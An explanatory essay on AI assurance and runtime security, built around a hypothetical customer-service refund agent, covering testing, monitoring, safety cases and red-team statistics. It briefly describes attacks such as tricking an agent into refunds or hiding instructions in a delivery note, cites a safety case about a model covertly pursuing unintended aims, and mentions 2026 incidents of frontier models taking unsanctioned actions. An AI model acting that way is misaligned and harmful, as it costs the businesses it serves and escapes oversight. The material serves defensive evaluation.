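# AI assurance across the lifecycle: testing before release, monitoring in operation, and analysis afterwards

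## What AI assurance means and how it differs from runtime security

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether people can trust an AI system for a stated use, throughout its life. It starts with tests before release, continues in production (live use by real users or on real work), and includes the study of logs, complaints and incidents after the system has acted. Runtime security is narrower. It consists of the controls that detect or block attacks, misuse and forbidden actions while a system is running. People often confuse the two because companies sell both to the same buyers in similar terms, and some teams do both jobs.

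Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent, an AI system that takes actions with software tools as well as writing replies. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and grants refunds. Runtime security is meant to stop the payment if someone who never bought anything talks the agent into granting a refund. Assurance means finding out how often the agent pays refunds it shouldn't, and in what circumstances, and giving the shop's finance director good reason to believe the figure.

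### Three definitions

The term "assurance" comes from accountancy and was later adopted in cyber security and quality management, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). In accountancy, an outside accountant who doesn't run the company examines its books and gives an opinion on them, so that investors who will never see the books have some basis for judging the company. The guide describes assurance in general as the process of "measuring, evaluating and communicating" something about a system, document, product or organisation. AI assurance applies this process to the trustworthiness of AI.

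Measuring, evaluating and communicating are separate jobs, and assurance requires all three. Measuring means gathering data, in numbers or in words, on how the system functions and what effects it might have in different settings. Evaluating means using that data to judge the risks, for instance against benchmarks from a standard or a regulator. Communicating means giving the result to the people who need it, in a report, a dashboard or perhaps one day a certificate. For the refund agent, somebody counts the wrongful refunds in a test, somebody decides whether the shop can accept that rate, and somebody tells the finance director.

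The UK government repeated this wording in a November 2024 study of the assurance market and in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). BCS, the British professional body for computing, adopted it in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance*. Under the roadmap, the firm that develops a system, the firm that deploys it, or an outside provider can carry out the assurance. Assurance therefore need not be independent, though an outsider will reasonably give less weight to a firm's assessment of itself.

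*The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader definition from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. MITRE defines assurance as a process for "discovering, assessing, and managing risk" throughout the life cycle so that the system benefits its stakeholders. Suppose tests show that the refund agent pays out wrongly in one case in fifty. The British definition requires only that the finance director receive and understand that figure, whereas MITRE's also requires someone to reduce the risk. Because assurance then includes redesign, staff training and security controls, it becomes hard to distinguish from risk management in general.

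Ward and colleagues reviewed about 50 documents containing assurance schemes and sorted what they found into 11 categories and 66 specific needs. Security is one category, alongside others such as privacy, safety and interpretability. They also found that the schemes often defined terms inconsistently or not at all, so anyone who sees "assurance" in a contract may need to ask what the other party means by it.

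*AssuranceOps*, from DNV, a Norwegian company best known for certifying ships, describes the aim of assurance as justified confidence that a system suits its intended use. It compares assurance to a court case, in which a lawyer has a claim to establish, evidence for it, and an argument that connects them. DNV's example is a vision system on an autonomous ship. The claim is that the ship can navigate safely in fog, and the evidence might include simulations, test results and monitoring logs. The structured argument that connects them is called an assurance case. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a set of slides by DNV researcher Hafver (2025), uses the definition of assurance from the international standard ISO 15026-1: "Grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved".

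The DNV definition is probably the most useful to practitioners, because nobody can test "trustworthiness" as such, but they can test whether an agent wrongly refunds more than a given share of cases under given conditions. The word "justified" also matters, because a polished demonstration can produce confidence that isn't warranted once you know how the presenter picked the examples.

The British verbs and DNV's claim together give a workable definition of AI assurance: measuring and evaluating the evidence for a claim, then communicating the result, and continuing to do so for as long as the system is in use. MITRE's "managing" is better left to somebody else where possible, because a person who both fixes a risk and reports on it has a motive to report that the fix worked.

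### Before release, during operation and afterwards

Researchers commonly divide AI assurance by when it happens. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents, divides it into upfront, runtime and post hoc assurance. Upfront assurance includes hazard analysis, simulation and red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weak points. Runtime assurance includes anomaly detection, narrow permissions for tools, the ability to roll back, and release to a few users at first. Post hoc assurance relies on detailed records and failure analysis. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same division for the oversight of advanced AI: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them during use and investigating incidents afterwards.

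Qi and colleagues add another tier for what developers do during training, such as building safety constraints into the learning process. The shop in the example most likely buys a finished model and has no control over its training. The shop's tests of the agent before release will show whether that training worked, so three stages are enough here.

The stages differ in what people can know at the time. Before release, testers write the customers' messages themselves and know which refunds are correct, but they have to guess what customers will send. In operation, the messages are real, but nobody knows yet which refunds were mistakes. People discover some of the mistakes later, through complaints and checks on a sample of past cases, after the money has been paid out. Qi and colleagues describe feeding these findings back into the work before release, by updating the list of threats and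 the regression tests (tests built from past failures and rerun on each new version).

However, the survey's runtime tier includes shields that block unsafe actions and limits on which tools an agent may use. These protect people, but they may not count as assurance, depending on how the term is defined.

### Protection and evidence

Firms that sell runtime security describe it in similar terms. Lasso Security describes platforms that run alongside AI applications and agents, "observing and enforcing controls as execution happens". The idea is older than AI agents. The US standards agency NIST has an entry for ordinary software in its catalogue of security controls, which the website myctrl.tools reproduces under *Runtime Application Self-Protection*. It describes instruments inside a running program that detect and block attempts to exploit its flaws, using information unavailable to a firewall,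 which monitors only network traffic.

Another vendor, Arcjet, offers a useful test for sorting such products in *Pre-Runtime vs Post-Runtime AI Security Tooling*: "If this tool fires, does the action still execute?" A tool detects if the action still executes and enforces if it doesn't. A classifier that scores each reply and sends the scores to a dashboard may run live, but it has prevented nothing if the customer has already read the reply. Runtime security covers both kinds of tool, since an alert may prompt a person to respond, but only enforcement stops the refund in question.

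Runtime security protects the shop, for example by stopping a false refund, and the shop benefits at that moment even if nobody there hears about it. Assurance produces evidence, which is useful only once somebody reads it and uses it to make a decision. The reader may be a manager choosing whether to release the agent, a regulator, or a customer thinking of buying it. According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the British trade association techUK, investors now require assurance evidence in due diligence, and insurers consider assurance practices when deciding on cover.

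Runtime security and assurance also differ in timing. Arcjet puts the time available to most blocking controls at single-digit or low tens of milliseconds, because every user waits while the control runs. Assurance evidence must be ready when someone has to make a decision, which might be next week or next quarter. Either can therefore succeed while the other fails. A control can work perfectly without anyone learning more about the agent, and an assurance team can correctly conclude that the agent is unfit for use while it continues to make payments.

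Security engineers made much the same distinction well before the current generation of AI. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) defines security controls as safeguards or countermeasures. It defines assurance separately, as "grounds for confidence" that the chosen controls, as designed and implemented, are effective.

### A security product under assessment

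In November 2026 the AI Gateway, a runtime control sold by the British company FIOR (founded in 2025), went through an assurance exercise. The gateway sits between a firm's agents and the systems they use. Each agent gets a cryptographic certificate as its identity. When an agent attempts an action, the gateway checks the request against the firm's policy and its lists of approved models and tools, and blocks anything outside them before it runs. This is clearly enforcement by Arcjet's test.

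NCC Group, a security consultancy, assessed the gateway under a method from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The trade publication Biometric Update, in *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, reports 72 security claims, a figure that comes from FIOR. The assessors work from the vendor's own evidence and give each claim one of four grades: met, unmet, in doubt, or dependent on an assumption. They recorded no unmet claims, no assumptions and one doubt, because FIOR had not satisfied them that people with disabilities can securely install, use and maintain the product.

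NCC Group's assessment gives buyers better evidence than FIOR's word, but it does not change how many actions the gateway blocks. Biometric Update sets out the limits of that evidence. The findings apply only to version 26.2, later releases need a new assessment, and the result is not a certification. Most importantly, the method examines whether a product can protect itself from attack. It does not establish that every advertised security function works, or that the product stops every kind of malicious behaviour by an agent.

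If the shop put its refund agent behind this gateway, it could therefore cite the report as evidence that the gateway itself is hard to subvert. But the report doesn't show how many false refunds the gateway catches, so the shop would have to find that out.

The assessors also documented outbound connections to a control system that FIOR hosts, although FIOR said that no information leaves the customer's premises. They didn't specify what data those connections carry, so the report doesn't prove FIOR wrong, but it gives a buyer a reason to ask. A buyer who only watched the gateway block things would not have known to ask about this.

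### Where the two overlap

AI assurance and runtime security are less clearly separate than the FIOR case suggests. The UK government calls safe and secure data and systems a "key baseline requirement" of AI assurance. Evidence from testing depends on security because, if an intruder can alter the test data or swap the model, last month's results can no longer be relied on to describe the current system. Security can also be one of the properties that assurance tests, and MITRE's list includes "secure" among the things a system may need to be.

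Security also begins before a system is running. The European standard EN 304 223 sets minimum security measures for the whole life cycle of an AI system, against threats such as the poisoning of training data, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains. A table in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* marks evaluation and red teaming as security work at all four of its life-cycle stages, and runtime monitoring at only the last two. Assurance and security both happen before and after launch, so the common shorthand that puts assurance before launch and security after it is wrong.

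Google's security assurance practice is a harder test of the distinction between assurance and runtime security, because much of the work goes on continuously after launch. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) describes the practice as an effort to reach high confidence that the company's security controls enforce its security policies. It compares this to quality assurance in a factory. Other teams design, build and operate the controls, and the assurance teams check and improve that work. The main functions are red teaming, scanning for known vulnerabilities, gathering intelligence about attackers, and detection and response.

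Most of that fits NIST's old distinction well enough, but detection and response does not. When response staff find an intruder, they contain and neutralise the attack. That is protection, yet Google includes it in what it calls assurance. The same staff also take part in red-team exercises, which produce evidence of whether they can detect and stop an attack. Organisation charts and product labels are therefore poor guides to whether an activity is protection or assurance. The distinction still holds for outputs, because a given piece of work can provide protection, evidence or both.

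Records from a runtime control are the most common case of both, and the easiest to misread. Suppose the shop's filter blocked 40 fraudulent refund requests last month. That count doesn't show how well the filter works, because the log of blocked requests would be the same whether there were 50 fraudulent requests or 400. The filter's recall, the share of real failures it catches, would be 80% in the first case and 10% in the second. To find out which is true, somebody has to look for the frauds that got through, because the filter's own records can't identify them.

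### The argument for putting runtime controls first

Some security vendors would say that this gives evidence too much importance. They have products to sell, but their argument deserves serious consideration. Palo Alto Networks' *Drift, Noise, and Manipulation* calls runtime security "the Only Way to Trust AI in the Wild", and one of its examples is a customer-service bot that a user tricks into refunding an order that doesn't exist.

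The argument begins with the limits of testing. Arcjet writes that pre-release testing "never sees live input, so it cannot stop an attack that arrives after deployment". Palo Alto Networks adds the problem of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour. Customers pick up new slang and markets shift, so a test passed in spring is weaker evidence by autumn. Grzelak and colleagues at Google are not arguing for this position, but they acknowledge that large models are so complex that good results on a sample of inputs cannot rule out bad behaviour on a different input crafted by an attacker. Even repeating the same input may produce a different output.

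Analysis afterwards has the opposite weakness, since it comes too late. Palo Alto Networks is scornful about logs that someone will review next week, and FIOR likewise argues that inventories, written policies and after-the-fact monitoring cannot stop an unauthorised action in real time. Stopping a novel attack that the tests missed therefore requires a control that acts during the attack. Without one, a shop with an excellent test report still loses money to the first trick its testers did not think of. Having the control may reduce that loss, even if the shop has no test report.

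Part of this has official support. After incidents in 2026 in which frontier models took unsanctioned actions, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at the NCSC, said that "Relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough." In the same statement he asked for strong safeguards from the outset and plans for responding to the unexpected, so he was arguing for real-time oversight without ranking it above other measures.

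The vendors are right that evidence alone does not block a payment, but when they speak of "trust" they assume that the control works, and the shop needs a way to check that. In a 2026 paper reported by IT Brief UK, the testing company NSS Labs argued that buyers of AI security products need a clearer way to tell whether controls do what their makers claim, and that the checks should be independent, adversarial and close to real use. (NSS Labs has an interest here too, as does DNV when it recommends assurance.) The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, mentioned both needs in December. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he says that the tools to protect the UK already exist, and that what is new is the urgency with which they need to be "implemented and assured".

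Many failures are also not attacks. For example, the refund agent might misread the returns policy and refund an honest customer for something she bought too long ago. The agent has permission to grant refunds, the amount is ordinary, and nobody has tried to trick it. A control will stop that payment only if someone has written a rule for the case, and people learn that they need the rule from testing or from studying past mistakes. Arcjet accepts more of this than its rivals do. It says that only enforcement prevents an outcome in real time, but that a complete programme needs all three stages. It warns that without detection data, teams choose their blocking thresholds arbitrarily and never revisit them.

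The two sides are closer in practice than the slogans suggest, because a well-chosen control makes the evidence easier to get. Grzelak and colleagues recommend surrounding a model with fixed rules in ordinary code, which engineers can test separately and predictably. For the shop, such a rule might require a person's approval for any refund above £50. Nobody can test every message a customer might send, but a few dozen tests can check a £50 limit quite thoroughly. The finance director then needs an answer only about small refunds. This is a good reason to put certain controls in place early, though it is rather different from the one the vendors give.

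### Governance, audit and MLOps

AI governance is the widest of three neighbouring terms that also cause confusion. The UK government uses it for the laws, regulations, policies, institutions and norms through which people make decisions about AI. In a sponsored post for ISACA, an association of IT auditors and governance professionals, the training company QA compares it with aviation. The regulator's rules and the airline's policies are governance, and the inspections, tests and maintenance checks that show an aircraft to be airworthy are assurance. At the shop, governance sets how many wrongful refunds are tolerable and who answers for them, while assurance provides evidence on whether the agent stays within that limit.

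Audit is one of several assurance methods. The British guide lists bias audits and compliance audits alongside risk assessment, impact assessment and formal verification, which often means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement. The UK government's later roadmap describes auditing as "one specialism within a wider assurance profession", and a relatively mature one.

MLOps (machine learning operations) is the engineering routine for training, releasing and running models. It is the easiest of the three to mistake for assurance because it involves so much testing and monitoring. DNV separates them by their outputs: MLOps produces working models and monitoring metrics, while assurance produces a structured argument and justified confidence in claims. Both may use the same graph, such as one showing the share of requests that end in a refund. If that share climbs from 4% to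 6%, an MLOps engineer might retrain the agent or go back to the previous version. Someone responsible for assurance has to work out whether the claim tested before release still holds, and which tests to run again.

DNV objects that in traditional assurance this second job often happens late and by hand, so the argument on file gradually stops matching the system in use. DNV wants it to be continuous, with real-time monitoring and regular updates to the evidence. But a team can keep evidence up to date only if it has said what the evidence is meant to show, and DNV finds that a good MLOps setup typically doesn't include explicit claims about the system.

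## Stating the claim and planning the evidence

Assurance starts by replacing the question "is the refund agent safe?" with claims that evidence could show to be false. Suppose the agent handles 50,000 conversations a day, and the shop claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 ends in a refund outside company policy. If checks on a large sample show a much higher rate, the claim is false.

Even this claim needs definitions. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses the example of an insulin pump whose makers want to claim it is "adequately safe for routine use". The pump is defined as the device in the design document, routine use as what the user's guide describes, and adequately safe as meaning that the risk of every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. For the shop, "the agent" has to mean one model version with particular instructions, tools and permissions, and "company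 policy" has to mean the policy text as of a particular date. An agent that refused every refund would satisfy the shop's claim, so the shop needs another claim about customers whom the agent wrongly turns away.

If a claim doesn't define its terms, reviewers have to. Google DeepMind published a safety case (an assurance case about safety) arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. Six outside reviewers, who describe their work in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), praised the case as unusually explicit but found no definition of "severe harm". They defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

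The definition of severe harm affects the argument. DeepMind's case assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers offer two counter-examples. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. A bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 cost the firm more than $460 million, which isn't severe by the reviewers' own definition.

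### Choosing the threshold

The threshold should depend on the harm each failure does and the volume of use. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop £30 on average, and the finance director will tolerate losing £150 a day. That allows 5 wrong refunds a day, or 1 in 10,000 at a volume of 50,000 a day. Even at that low rate, the shop would make about 1,800 wrong refunds a year and lose roughly £55,000. If the volume doubles, the same rate allows 10 wrong refunds a day, so the finance director needs to review the threshold.

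The rate also depends on its denominator. If the agent handles 50,000 conversations a day and 4% end in a refund, it pays 2,000 refunds a day. Five wrong refunds are then 1 in 10,000 conversations but 1 in 400 refunds, and a salesperson will prefer to quote the first figure. In *R-BED*, a November proposal for connecting evidence about AI systems to decisions about releasing them, Srivastava (2026) asks that every rate come with its unit and denominator.

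Average loss can be low even when the loss on a single day could be very large, for example if someone posts a working trick online and 500 people use it in one morning. Srivastava therefore separates expected loss from "stressed" loss, which is the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible. Even if its average loss is low, the shop still needs to check whether it could withstand such a day. One way to limit the loss would be a daily cap on total refunds.

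The shop also has to record its threshold before anyone sees the results. Srivastava requires this, and counts a claim as supported only if the upper end of the statistical uncertainty range is within the threshold. In the proposal's worked example, which also uses an invented refund agent, testers try 25 times to force through a refund above the agent's limit, and none succeeds. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 13.7%. The threshold was 10%, so the claim remains unresolved.

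A team that chose its threshold afterwards might well have found 15% reasonable. A team can have good reasons to loosen a threshold later, but if the refund agent's limit is raised to 1 in 5,000, the finance director has to agree to lose £300 a day.

### DNV's four steps and MITRE's plan

DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), a recommended practice with the number DNV-RP-0671, provides a procedure for getting from claims to evidence. DNV describes four steps:

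1. Define the basis. The shop describes the system, asks the people with a stake in it what they care about, and drafts initial claims.
2. Plan the work. It chooses how to support each claim, with most effort where the risk is greatest and it knows least.
3. Substantiate the claims. It gathers evidence from tests, simulations and monitoring.
4. Evaluate the risks. It decides whether the evidence justifies confidence, and changes the system if not.

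The steps form a loop because a changed system needs new evidence. The practice doesn't cover an organisation's management systems or work processes, so the shop would need other guidance on running its refunds team.

The process in MITRE's *AI Assurance* (2024) has four similar steps and produces a document called the AI Assurance Plan. Developers complete the analysis before deployment, and the plan then stays with the system. In one example, a drone maker wants certification for flight software containing AI. Its plan lists the rules that apply, any gaps in them, the evidence so far and the work still to do. Once the drones are flying, the developers use the same plan to decide what safety data to collect.

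*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), developed for the US Department of Defense, separates the plan from the assurance case. The plan sets out who will do which work, when and with what resources, both to build the case and to maintain it. It includes instructions for monitoring the system, handling incidents and reassessing the system, and lists the events that trigger a reassessment. It makes sense to write these instructions and triggers before launch, because a team that has watched an agent behave well for six months will probably think of fewer reasons to distrust it.

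### Splitting the claim

The shop cannot test the whole claim directly before release, because the claim depends on real customers and on staff doing their normal work. But it can split the claim into parts and look for evidence on each. DNV does this in its example of a ship in fog. The claim that the ship can navigate safely is supported by two others, that the vision model copes with poor visibility and that the navigation system stays robust in those conditions.

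The refund agent's model proposes refunds. A guardrail, a filter or rule outside the model, checks each proposal and can block it. Access rights in the payment system limit what the agent can pay, and staff review refunds above £50. The figures below are illustrative.

| Part | Sub-claim | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It proposes a refund outside policy in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations | Before release, from conversations that testers write |
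| Guardrail | It blocks at least 90% of the wrong refunds that the model proposes | Before release, then in operation with planted cases |
| Access rights | The agent cannot pay more than £50 without a person's approval | Before release, from attempts to force such payments |
| Human review | Staff reject at least 80% of the wrong refunds above £50 that reach them | In operation, from known wrong refunds mixed into their work |
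| Whole system | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations ends in a wrong refund | Afterwards, from checks on a sample of past conversations |

Together, the claims must keep wrong refunds within the limit of 5 a day. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the model proposes 50 wrong refunds a day, and the guardrail lets 5 through. If one of those is for more than £50, it goes to a member of staff, who catches it four times in five. That leaves about 4.2 wrong refunds a day, just under the limit. This sum also depends on the claim about access rights being true, because without the £50 limit the agent could bypass the staff.

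This arithmetic is correct only if the guardrail blocks 90% of this model's mistakes. Testers may have measured the 90% on wrong refunds they invented, while the model and the guardrail may both rely on the same out-of-date returns policy. The guardrail might then miss all of the model's mistakes and let 50 a day through. Srivastava says to allow for this unless somebody has shown that the controls fail independently. The chance that both fail can be as high as the smaller of their two failure rates, here 1 in 1,000.

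Srivastava is equally strict about human review, and gives it no credit until someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload. The table places that evidence in operation because a reviewer who catches every planted error when work is light may approve nearly everything when there is a backlog.

### When the evidence stops counting

All this evidence describes the system at the time of the test. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) uses the term "evidence decay" for the way it goes out of date. An agent's memory can fill with outdated assumptions, or a tool can start to work differently under the same name, and the original claim becomes stale even though the agent never fails a test. Evidence therefore needs an expiry date and invalidation conditions, which are events specified in advance that would make it no longer count. For the refund agent, these conditions should include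 a new model version, a new tool and a new group of users.

R-BED has the most detailed scheme for tracking whether evidence is still valid. Each piece of evidence has a record that lists the exact configuration tested, a review date, the events that would invalidate the evidence and the components it depends on. The team grades each dependency as critical, relevant or peripheral. By default, a major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, and a minor change requires a retest. A major change to a peripheral component only requires a person to confirm that the result still holds.

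If the shop switches to a new model, it can no longer rely on its conversation tests, and it has to measure the guardrail again because the new model will make different mistakes. The tests of the £50 limit still count, because the payment system enforces the limit whatever the model does. But a new tool for issuing gift vouchers would cast doubt on those tests, since vouchers might offer a way around the limit. Opening the agent to business customers with their own returns terms changes none of the components on Srivastava's list, so the shop has to add that trigger itself.

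The expiry date guards against changes the shop may not notice. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. A year after the first round, providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn another from the access route used in the audit. The remaining model had the same name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and broke the promise in both cases that Facchini could check.

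One surviving model is not enough to estimate how quickly evidence goes out of date, but the study shows that customers can't rely on noticing a new version. Facchini would prefer to tie new audits to changes in the model, which providers would have to announce. Without that requirement, the shop's fallback is to schedule new audits by date.

R-BED also relies on people declaring every dependency, and they often miss some. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, replayed 38,083 changes to 714 public machine-learning projects, reusing an old result whenever none of its declared dependencies had changed. This avoided 83.4% of the reruns, which supports invalidating evidence selectively. But in 3.3% of changes, it reused a result even though code or settings behind it had changed, and this happened in 31% of projects. Tracing imported code automatically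 reduced the 3.3% to 0.4% and still avoided 81.6% of the reruns.

The argument for expiry conditions is stronger than the argument for R-BED's version of them. Srivastava states that nobody has validated any part of R-BED empirically and lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including that teams can keep the records with acceptable overhead. The scheme also has no rule for many small changes that add up to a large one.

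The common alternative, writing the assurance case once for the launch and then filing it, is worse, though. The aviation standard DO-330 treats evidence as invalid after a change unless the applicant shows that it still holds. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), no current AI governance documents include a comparable statement, so by default their claims never expire. DeepMind's reviewers raised a similar concern. The company was improving some of the abilities whose absence its safety case relied on, so they wanted it to explain what behaviour would invalidate the case.

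### Do assurance cases argue for a foregone conclusion?

The people who write an assurance case usually want to release the system. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that a determined author can make a case for the safety of any system, safe or not. People who set out to prove safety will notice the evidence for it and explain away the rest. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a thread on an engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) adds that reviewers have the same bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, reject some of the objections to them but call this one credible.

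Both sides cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Leveson says the investigation held the use of safety cases primarily responsible. Hawkins quotes the investigator, Charles Haddon-Cave, as finding that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. That finding is a criticism of a bad safety case more than of the method, but it doesn't show that companies can be relied on to write good ones.

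Hawkins's remedy is to have the people writing the argument challenge it as they go. At each level, they list ways the argument could be wrong, then rebut each challenge, change the system, add evidence or arrange monitoring for it. They also keep a record of the challenges. For the insulin pump, this showed that allergic reactions were missing from the list of hazards.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, also want authors to ask whether they would expect to see the same evidence if the claim were false. One measure they discuss uses *p*, the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and *q*, the chance of seeing it if the claim is false:

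$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

The measure is near 0 when the evidence hardly distinguishes the two possibilities and approaches 1 when the evidence is strong. Suppose the refund agent completes 200 test conversations without a mistake. The chance of that is about 98% if its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and about 82% if the rate is ten times higher. The measure is then 0.09, so the clean run barely supports the claim, and the shop needs a much larger test.

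Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements over exact figures. DeepMind's reviewers tried this kind of weighing and found the exercise useful but not the results. They got more from looking for counter-examples and from building counter-cases, which argue that the main claim is false. The shop could similarly ask someone outside the project to try to show that the agent makes more than 5 wrong refunds a day.

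These replies work better for the refund agent than for DeepMind's model. The shop can count wrong refunds after release, and a count of 40 a day would show that a biased argument was wrong. Nobody can check a claim about rare catastrophes by counting them after release, so the quality of the argument matters much more there, and Leveson's objection is strongest.

Leveson also points out that few objective studies compare safety cases with other approaches, and that civil aviation achieved its excellent record with prescriptive rules. Andrew Rae of the University of York, replying in the same thread, argued that somebody still has to judge whether a prescriptive rule suits the system, and that safety cases provide a place to do so. But he doubted that any industry, except possibly rail, used them properly and consistently. He suggested that the two sides design experiments together, and one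 of his questions was whether an explicit argument helps or hinders a reviewer looking for its weaknesses.

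## Designing and sizing the tests before release

The shop could test the language model inside its refund agent, or the finished agent with its instructions, order records, payment tool and guardrail. Its claim is about the finished agent, whereas published scores mostly describe models. The same model can score very differently in different products. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested complete commercial products on 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their core business. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex. With 94 tasks, the exact gap is uncertain, but a buyer who knew only the model could not have predicted the score.

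Singapore has pushed harder than most governments for testing AI applications. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) argues that most testing effort has gone into the safety of models and should shift to the reliability of the systems built on them, because an application works in a specific context and has more parts that can fail. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from IMDA, the country's digital regulator, turned lessons from that pilot into voluntary guidelines.

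A team that tests only the whole agent may see it fail without knowing why. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap* and found teams that had collected plenty of results but couldn't act on them. These teams couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieval of documents or the model. The shop can avoid much of this problem by logging what each part did in every test: the order record the agent looked up, the refund the model proposed and the guardrail's decision. The same log provides evidence for the separate claims about the model and the guardrail.

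### Four kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. It lets the shop compare models on equal terms with little effort, which helps it choose one to build on. But a public benchmark doesn't contain the shop's returns policy, and its average score can hide how a model does on the kind of work the shop needs. In AlphaEval, for example, scores ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources.

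A scenario test puts the agent in a realistic situation, with a customer, records and tools, and checks what it does. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, built a simulated online shop selling computer parts, and people with customer-support experience wrote 150 tasks for it. The best model in December 2025 failed about 40% of them. That score doesn't apply to current models, but the individual failures are still instructive. Several models searched the catalogue for the brand "Vortex Labs", which the database spelled "VortexLabs", and told the customer that the shop didn't stock it. In another task, GPT-5 had to find returns that staff had filed under "other". One customer had written that their son had bought something without permission, and that they noticed only when the package arrived. GPT-5 didn't recognise this as a return, although the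 customer had the goods.

Nobody was attacking the agent in either case. Scenario tests are good at finding failures like these in ordinary work, but they cover only the situations their writers thought to include.

Red teams look for failures that ordinary customers would rarely cause. The shop's red team might forge receipts, pretend to be a manager or hide instructions in a delivery note, using a copy of the payment system so that no money moves. One successful attack proves that the failure is possible, however many tests the system passed before it.

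In expert review, a returns manager, a fraud investigator or a lawyer reads the design, the policy and a sample of transcripts. These experts can find errors in the policy itself, such as a failure to specify who gets the refund when the item was a gift. Automated tests will probably miss this gap because their correct answers come from the same policy. But experts can read only a limited number of transcripts, and a few hundred without errors are weak evidence about rare failures.

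### Why red-teaming doesn't give a failure rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) says that red-teaming was traditionally a way to learn what kinds of attack work. Teams now increasingly report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If an attack works 1% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker with 100 tries will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Two teams could therefore report 1% and 63% for the same agent. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published comparisons commonly mix incompatible measures. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) notes that there is also no consensus on what counts as success.

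If the shop's red team obtains a false refund in 12 of 200 attempts, that 6% can't be taken as the share of customers' conversations that will end in a false refund, because most customers aren't trying to cheat. To convert one figure into the other, the shop would need to know how many customers will attack, how skilled they are and how long they will persist, none of which it knows before release. More generally, Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a measured harm rate is specific to the combination of model, attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method, and that changing any of them changes the rate.

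Kaur nevertheless thinks that red-teaming can be very strong evidence. If a procedure breaks 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break the refund agent improves the odds that the agent is acceptable ninefold. The shop would need about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a harmful result to get the same improvement, if the question is whether the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that. But if the red-teaming procedure also breaks 90% of acceptable systems, its failure to break the agent is no evidence either way.

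Those percentages are invented, and a real team seldom knows the figures for its own red-teamers. The shop could estimate them roughly by giving its red-teamers both the real agent and a deliberately weakened copy, without telling them which is which.

Red-team tests in which every attack fails also cover only single attempts, whereas a fraudster can try again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies dangerous tasks that an AI agent must complete in steps. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tests of each step. Under the paper's assumptions, if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, testers can claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they can claim this for only 10 attempts.

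A fraudster faces a similar chain of steps, such as passing the identity check, then persuading the agent that a parcel came back, then redirecting the payment. If the agent remembers that the identity check was passed, the fraudster has to pass it only once. The shop should therefore run its test attacks under the same memory and lockout rules that customers will face.

### Scenarios from real work

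*Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, AI Verify Foundation's account of its pilot's methods, lists four choices in designing a test: the risks, the metrics, the input data and the evaluator who judges the output. The pilot had 17 sets of participants, and the paper reports that knowing which tests to run and how to interpret the results was harder than running the tests.

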